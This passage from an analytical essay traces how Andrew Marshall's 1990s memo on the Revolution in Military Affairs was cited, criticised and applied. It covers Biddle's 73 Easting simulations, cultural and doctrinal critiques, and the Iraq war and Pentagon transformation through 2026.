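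Analysts remained preoccupied with equipment after the change of name. Cooper (1994), a defense consultant, complained in *Another View of the Revolution in Military Affairs* that they still spent too much effort identifying the key technologies, "perhaps because of the original MTR terminology." In the paper, which he presented at the Army War College conference, he said that almost everyone in the debate now accepted that a revolution involved operations and organization as well as technology. They disagreed about which mattered most, and even about whether this revolution was beginning or nearly over. He feared that the Pentagon would look for a "silver bullet" technology, neglect questions of strategy and organization, and spend scarce money on programs that had little to do with future threats.

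Cooper also asked whether the leading military power should want a revolution at all. When Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, it made its own large fleet of older battleships obsolete and let its rivals compete from a more equal start. The United States held a similar lead in the 1990s. Marshall's "RMA Update" suggests in answer that other countries would try to exploit the new technologies whatever the United States did. That is a good reason to study the revolution and experiment with it, but a weaker reason to be the first to rebuild an entire force.

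Metz and Kievit, writing a year later at the Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute, found that strategists still had no mature theory of military revolutions. The literature had concentrated on defining them and describing future capabilities, and it offered few policy choices. They worried about a "band-width problem," in which a force prepares so thoroughly for one type of opponent that a different type can defeat it. Medieval knights, for example, trained to fight other knights and then lost to archers and pikemen. The army's plans for a "digitized" force still looked to them like plans for tank battles against the Warsaw Pact with new technology added.

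They proposed an autonomous organization to study the revolution, as RAND had studied nuclear strategy in the 1950s. They noted that an armor officer who is about to return to a tank unit can hardly argue for an army without tanks. They also observed that every analysis of the revolution came from the military or from civilians with military ties. Agreement among these writers is therefore weaker evidence than one would expect from the number of publications.

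### Who cited the memo

Metz and Kievit cited the memo's second version in three notes, as well as citing the wider idea. One of those notes is for a quotation in which Marshall says that "longer term questions and issues" should be addressed. Metz and Kievit replied that they *must* be. Neither man was on Marshall's staff, so researchers outside ONA were using the memo by June 1995, though ONA had helped organize their college's conference the year before.

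Lesser had adopted the idea without citing the memo, although his bibliography includes more than two dozen lectures and unpublished papers, among them a 1993 paper by Krepinevich and the memorandum that authorized the task forces. One of his main lessons, that the countries with the better operational concepts and organizational changes gained "a decisive edge," is very close to Marshall's. He could have learned this from Krepinevich, whose definition of a revolution he used. The idea also had an audience in Congress by 1995, when the Congressional Research Service issued Galdi's *Revolution in military affairs* (1995), which described three conceptions of the current revolution and the questions it raised for legislators.

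Later writers cited the memo for different purposes. Tomes (2004), in *Military Innovation and the Origins of the American Revolution in Military Affairs*, used it to date the debate. He quoted the political scientist James Der Derian, who wrote in 2001 that the American idea was "only an idea in the wind" when Marshall circulated the eight-page memo. Adamsky cited it in 2010 for the claim that the most important competition is intellectual. Watts, the only one of these writers who served in Marshall's office, cited it for the forecast about precision strike.

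Lawrence posted a copy of the memo online in March 2025 so that he could find it easily, and linked to a post about the closing of ONA. He said that he did not want to debate the memo and that he had always believed in an *evolution* in military affairs. His post is evidence that defense analysts still considered the memo worth keeping after more than thirty years, but not that they agreed with it.

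These examples do not give a reliable count of citations. The memo was an internal document, so it has no publisher or journal record that a citation index could link to. Writers also describe it in different ways, and some may have cited it from another author's footnote without reading it. Readers can easily confuse its title and subject with those of other ONA papers, and the words "second version" imply an earlier text.

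Marshall's wording also reached readers under other people's names. In a spring 1994 article, FitzSimonds and van Tol repeated the memo's forecast that precision strike might become "the dominant operational approach," using the same words. Metz and Kievit then quoted the forecast from that article, although they had the memo and cited the page on which Marshall made it. Joint Force Quarterly reprinted the article in 1998, so officers who had never heard of the memo could read and quote one of its main predictions.

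## How critics and later wars tested the argument, 1996 to 2026

Marshall's argument raises three questions that can be answered independently: whether a revolution was under way in the 1990s, whether concepts and organization matter more than technology, and whether the Pentagon followed his advice.

### Revolution or gradual change

Lawrence said he believed in evolution but did not argue for it. Gray gives reasons to take that view seriously, although he still accepts the idea of revolution. He writes that a new way of fighting takes years to mature, and nobody can be certain that it is revolutionary until it has succeeded in battle. Even then, other factors may have contributed to the success. In March 1918 German infantry used fairly new tactics to break into the British lines, but an incompetent defense and thick fog also helped them. Gray cites the historian Jeremy Black, who saw no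 agreed criteria for measuring military change or deciding when it amounts to a revolution. Stephen Biddle went further in 2005, according to CSBA's *The Likely Future Course of the Revolution in Military Affairs* (2010), and argued that the definitions RMA supporters used did not identify a single period of revolutionary change in conventional war since 1918.

This dispute is partly about words, since under Krepinevich's definition a slow change can be both an evolution and a revolution. A more useful question is how much the conduct of war has changed. One rough measure is the share of munitions that were guided. In the air campaigns against Iraq, that share rose from about 8 percent in 1991 to about 65 percent in 2003, while the total number of munitions fell from more than 230,000 to fewer than 28,000.

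CSBA describes a workshop where some participants took these figures as evidence that the American military had moved well past the equivalent of the late 1920s in the interwar comparison. CSBA was not persuaded, because neither Iraq nor the Taliban had comparable weapons. It likened the American campaigns to Germany's attack on Poland in 1939 and judged that guided weapons had mostly made American forces better at "longstanding ways of fighting." A proper test would need an opponent with large numbers of guided weapons and the networks to aim them.

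Such opponents took longer to appear than most observers had expected. In a report announced in June 2011, Watts found that the United States was still the only power able to carry out networked precision strike worldwide, nearly two decades after Marshall's office had raised the subject (CSBA 2011). This fits poorly with the memo's premise that a lead in equipment is temporary, since the American lead had already lasted about five times as long as Germany's in armored warfare.

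The premise holds up better over longer periods. Murray, in *Thoughts on RMAs and the Rise of the West*, calls any immediate military or technical advantage "a wasting asset." In the fifteenth century, French cannon drove the English from their castles in France. Italian engineers responded with low, thick fortifications whose angled bastions covered one another with flanking fire. The first complete example dates from 1515, and by the 1530s the design had spread north of the Alps. It gave defenders the advantage for about two centuries. But more than sixty years passed between the French victory and that first fortress, so a government with such a lead could have relied on it for decades.

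By 2010 the American lead was starting to shrink. China had built radars that could find aircraft carriers far out to sea, and the head of US Pacific Command said China was testing a ballistic missile to hit them. American bases on Okinawa were already within range of an earlier version. CSBA also worried about cheaper, short-range weapons. In 2006 the Lebanese group Hezbollah fired some 4,000 rockets into Israel. Nearly all were unguided, and Hezbollah could aim most of them only at whole cities. With rockets that usually landed within 30 to 50 meters of the aim-point, it could have targeted particular buildings. Mahnken (2011), in *Weapons*, expected the spread of such weapons to reduce American power to intervene abroad "considerably."

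Much of that spread has since happened. China has brought anti-ship ballistic missiles into service, and since 2022 Russia and Ukraine have fought a long war in which both armies find targets with drones and strike them with guided weapons. That war comes closer to CSBA's test than either campaign against Iraq did. It suggests that many countries can now use precision strike at regional distances, but it is weaker evidence that any country has matched the American ability to use it worldwide, the ability Watts had measured.

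Two assessments from 2026 harshly criticize the American version of the idea. SLDinfo's *Lessons in Military Transformation* (2026) lists the RMA, network-centric warfare and effects-based operations as successive promises that ran into tight budgets, institutional resistance and "adversaries who declined to cooperate." Laird (2026), in *From Revolution to Reality*, writes that theorists of the 1990s expected precision and information to bring quick, decisive victories, and that they were wrong. Laird is right about what the theorists promised, but he describes the RMA as "a decisive, technology-driven rupture," the reading that Marshall's office had tried to prevent by changing the name. Marshall's conjecture was about the next several decades, so a disappointing war in the first of them does not refute it.

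### Skill, technology and the Battle of 73 Easting

*Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996) is the most careful early test of the claim that ideas matter more than equipment. Biddle asked why so few attackers died in the 1991 Gulf War. The American-led coalition lost 240 of its 795,000 troops, or fewer than one in 3,000. That was less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the 1967 Six-Day War. The best published prewar forecast of coalition losses was off by a factor of three, and most were off by more than a factor of ten.

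Biddle rejected explanations that relied on a single cause:

- **Bombing** had not removed the opposition. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the air campaign, and at least 600 of them belonged to units that fought back.
- **Better tanks** could not account for the result, because the US Marines attacked mainly in tanks of 1960s design and lost fewer of them than the army did. At the army's desert training center, a practice enemy with simulated Soviet T-72s almost always beat American units in the newer M1A1.
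- **Iraqi incompetence** was real, but earlier armies had fought about as badly without suffering so one-sided a defeat.

He concluded that skill and technology had multiplied each other's effects. New weapons had made old mistakes far more costly.

To check this, he used a computer reconstruction of the Battle of 73 Easting. On 26 February 1991 an American cavalry regiment met a brigade of Iraq's elite Republican Guard in a sandstorm. The Americans destroyed 113 armored vehicles and lost one to Iraqi fire. The Iraqis had made two serious mistakes. They had piled loose sand around their vehicles instead of digging them in, which made the vehicles easy to see and did almost nothing to stop a tank round. Their forward observation posts failed to send a warning, so many crews were out of their vehicles when the attack began.

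American forces exploited each Iraqi mistake with a particular technology. Thermal sights, which detect heat, let American gunners see exposed Iraqi vehicles through the sandstorm before the Iraqis could see the Americans. After weeks of unopposed bombing, Iraqi crews had learned to leave their tanks and take shelter at the first explosion. In simulations, Biddle varied these conditions and counted how many of the regiment's 68 armored vehicles the Iraqis destroyed.

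| American side | Iraqi side | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| As in the real battle | Both mistakes | 2 |
| As in the real battle | Warned, but not dug in | About 2 |
| As in the real battle | Dug in, but not warned | 5 |
| As in the real battle | Dug in and warned | Almost 50 |
| No thermal sights | Both mistakes | 16 |
| No thermal sights | Warned, but not dug in | 39 |
| No thermal sights or air supremacy | Both mistakes | 40 |
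| Strung-out formation | Both mistakes | More than 25 |

The fourth row shows why digging in mattered. A properly dug-in crew stays below ground level until it sees a target, so thermal sights cannot detect it at long range and the fight takes place close up. But correcting only one mistake barely helped the Iraqis while the Americans kept all their technology, so a defender facing such an attacker had to do nearly everything right.

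These results support Marshall's claim that the same equipment can produce very different outcomes, but they do not support his ranking. Correcting the Iraqi mistakes raised American losses from 2 vehicles to almost 50, and removing the two American technologies raised them from 2 to 40. On these numbers, neither factor clearly matters more, and the value of each depends on the other.

The skills that Biddle tested were also old. Western armies have posted troops in front of their main positions to give warning since at least the First World War, and digging in was not new either. Marshall wanted the Pentagon to search for new ways of fighting, but Biddle's evidence suggests that the bigger difference between the two sides in 1991 was how well they had mastered the familiar ones.

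The two men also gave conflicting advice about money. In 1994 Marshall was willing to let readiness fall in some units to pay for longer-term work. Biddle thought that a less skilled military was more dangerous than less advanced technology, and he warned against cutting training to protect new equipment. His warning only partly applied to Marshall, who wanted to pay for ideas and experiments as well as equipment. But cutting a unit's training would reduce the skill that Biddle found decisive, however the savings were spent.

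The study is limited because it simulated only one tank battle, in open desert. Biddle (1997) explained in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* that the "dug in and warned" case also assumed much more than two corrections. The simulated Iraqis had American skill in everything except the mistakes he deliberately introduced, so the figure of almost 50 describes an excellent army with Iraqi equipment. Biddle also did not design the study to test long-range precision strike, and air power affected the simulation mainly by keeping Iraqi crews out of their tanks.

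Other analysts explained the Gulf War victory differently. Daryl Press argued that either superior skill or superior technology would have been enough alone. Thomas Keaney gave most weight to air technology, while Thomas Mahnken and Watts emphasized "situation awareness." Biddle replied that Press had explained why the victory was one-sided but not why losses were a tenth of Israel's in 1967. Press had cited the battle of Wadi al-Batin to show that the M1A1's armor could defeat even a capable defender. Biddle answered that the armor was good but Iraqi gunnery there was very bad. At least 76 Iraqi tanks had scored only four to eleven hits at point-blank range, and the Iraqis had still destroyed four M1A1s.

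If Biddle is right, new weapons widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but change little between equally skilled ones, so the danger from the spread of precision strike depends partly on the skill of the armies that acquire it. The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) criticizes Chinese military writers for neglecting skill. It notes that they mentioned the quality of their troops but took the need for joint operations as the war's major lesson. But getting separate services to fight together is a matter of organization, so the Chinese had at least learned something close to Marshall's lesson.

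### How the Pentagon used the idea

By the early 2000s "transformation" had replaced "RMA" as the Pentagon's favored term. It meant a program to put the revolution into practice, and in 2002 Donald Rumsfeld told defense officials that the war on terrorism was no excuse to delay it. Gray writes that Marshall's office had treated the idea tentatively, but that "a profoundly technological view" of it prevailed once others took it up. He thought that American defense professionals had neglected to ask what political purposes the new forces would serve. He also thought that critics, himself included, had overcorrected. "Technology matters, even though it does not matter most," he writes, and good ideas and high morale may not save troops who meet a much better-armed enemy.

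Adamsky's *The Impact of Cultural Factors on the US Revolution in Military Affairs* offers a cultural explanation. He draws on research that describes American thinking as analytical, meaning that it breaks a problem into parts and works on each one. This suits engineers but makes it harder to see how sensors, weapons, doctrine and organization might change war together. A rich country could also win by producing more firepower than its enemies, so it had less need of military theory. Americans looked to the near future and expected problems to have technical solutions. As a result, Adamsky argues, Western armed forces sometimes bought a weapon because it was the newest available rather than because their doctrine called for it.

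This explains why the technological reading was so attractive, but it is too broad to explain everything. The same culture produced Marshall's office and, between the world wars, the US Navy's carrier aviation. Adamsky himself describes how the US Army, after failing in Vietnam, learned to think about whole campaigns instead of single battles, so the habit could change when a defeat made the need obvious. A simpler explanation for part of the pattern is that the Pentagon can budget for weapons more easily than for ideas.

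In *Crack in the Foundation*, a War College paper for which Biddle was his adviser, H. R. McMaster (2003) instead attacked the assumption that sensors and networks would bring near-certainty in war. McMaster had commanded one of the cavalry troops at 73 Easting, where his 9 tanks and 12 lighter armored vehicles destroyed 69 Iraqi armored vehicles in about 40 minutes. He credited better communications with making units more agile in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But in its documents the Pentagon had promised "dominant battlespace knowledge," which included the ability to predict an enemy's next actions with great confidence. In its new statement of how its forces would fight, the department warned that enemies would adapt and hide, but still treated the enemy as "a system of nodes and linkages."

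McMaster dated his paper 7 April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, and the war soon tested his argument. Adamsky reports that Richard Perle, a former Pentagon official, thought the invasion matched the vision of future war that Marshall and Wohlstetter had promoted. The American-led force quickly defeated Iraq's army and removed its government but could not secure the country. McMaster (2013), in *The Pipe Dream of Easy War*, blamed RMA thinking for underdeveloped war plans and too few troops to keep order. He wrote that until 2007 the coalition's strategy failed to deal with the political grievances of groups such as the Sunni Arabs, and insurgents recruited from these groups. In the city of Tal Afar in 2005, his regiment had to understand local rivalries, build trust with Iraqi forces and protect civilians, which it could not do from a distance.

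Perle and McMaster can both be right, because they were judging different parts of the war. It is harder to decide how much of the later failure to attribute to the RMA. A government that expected a short war might have neglected the occupation regardless of its theory of weapons, but a theory that predicted fast victory with small forces made this neglect easier to defend.

### Did the readers get it wrong, or the memo?

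Marshall's defenders can reply that these are faults of the people who used his idea. Adamsky takes this view and quotes Watts, who wrote that Marshall and Krepinevich had from the outset considered concepts and organization "if anything, more important" than technology. Watts also thought the Pentagon had probably not gone even a third of the way toward mastering the changes foreseen in 1992, which would mean it never really tried Marshall's advice.

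The reply answers some of the criticism well, because the memo's best-known passages do not promise certainty or easy victory. The 1992 assessment had even warned of insurgency in its account of the "Streetfighter State." Planners who had taken that passage seriously would have been better prepared for Iraq.

It works less well against McMaster's account of how transformation proceeded. In August 2002 Rumsfeld ordered the Joint Chiefs to write the new concepts of operation, and he intended to judge the services' proposals against them. McMaster reports that the department was already basing resource decisions on its view of future operations. This was close to the sequence Marshall had recommended in 1994, with the concept first and the weapons designed around it. But the concept the department adopted rested on a false assumption. Marshall had told officials to find the best concepts but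 had given them no reliable way to recognize a bad one before a war. He had wanted long experimentation for this purpose, and McMaster complained partly that the Pentagon had settled on its conclusions too soon.

Marshall is also partly responsible for the technological reading of his argument. His most repeated forecasts, in the memo and in his 1995 Senate testimony, were about precision strike and information superiority. He did not claim that better information would remove uncertainty, but officials who did could find encouragement in his words. Biddle's findings would be a problem for Marshall's argument even if readers had understood it better, because the findings concern the value of new concepts and the harm done by lower readiness.

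The search for ideas also required people with the time and authority to pursue it. CSBA observed that by 2008 and 2009 the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had left very few people in the American defense establishment thinking about military revolutions. James Baker succeeded Marshall as director of ONA in May 2015. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office closed. By late October he had restored it with lower standing and a smaller budget, and it remains part of the department.
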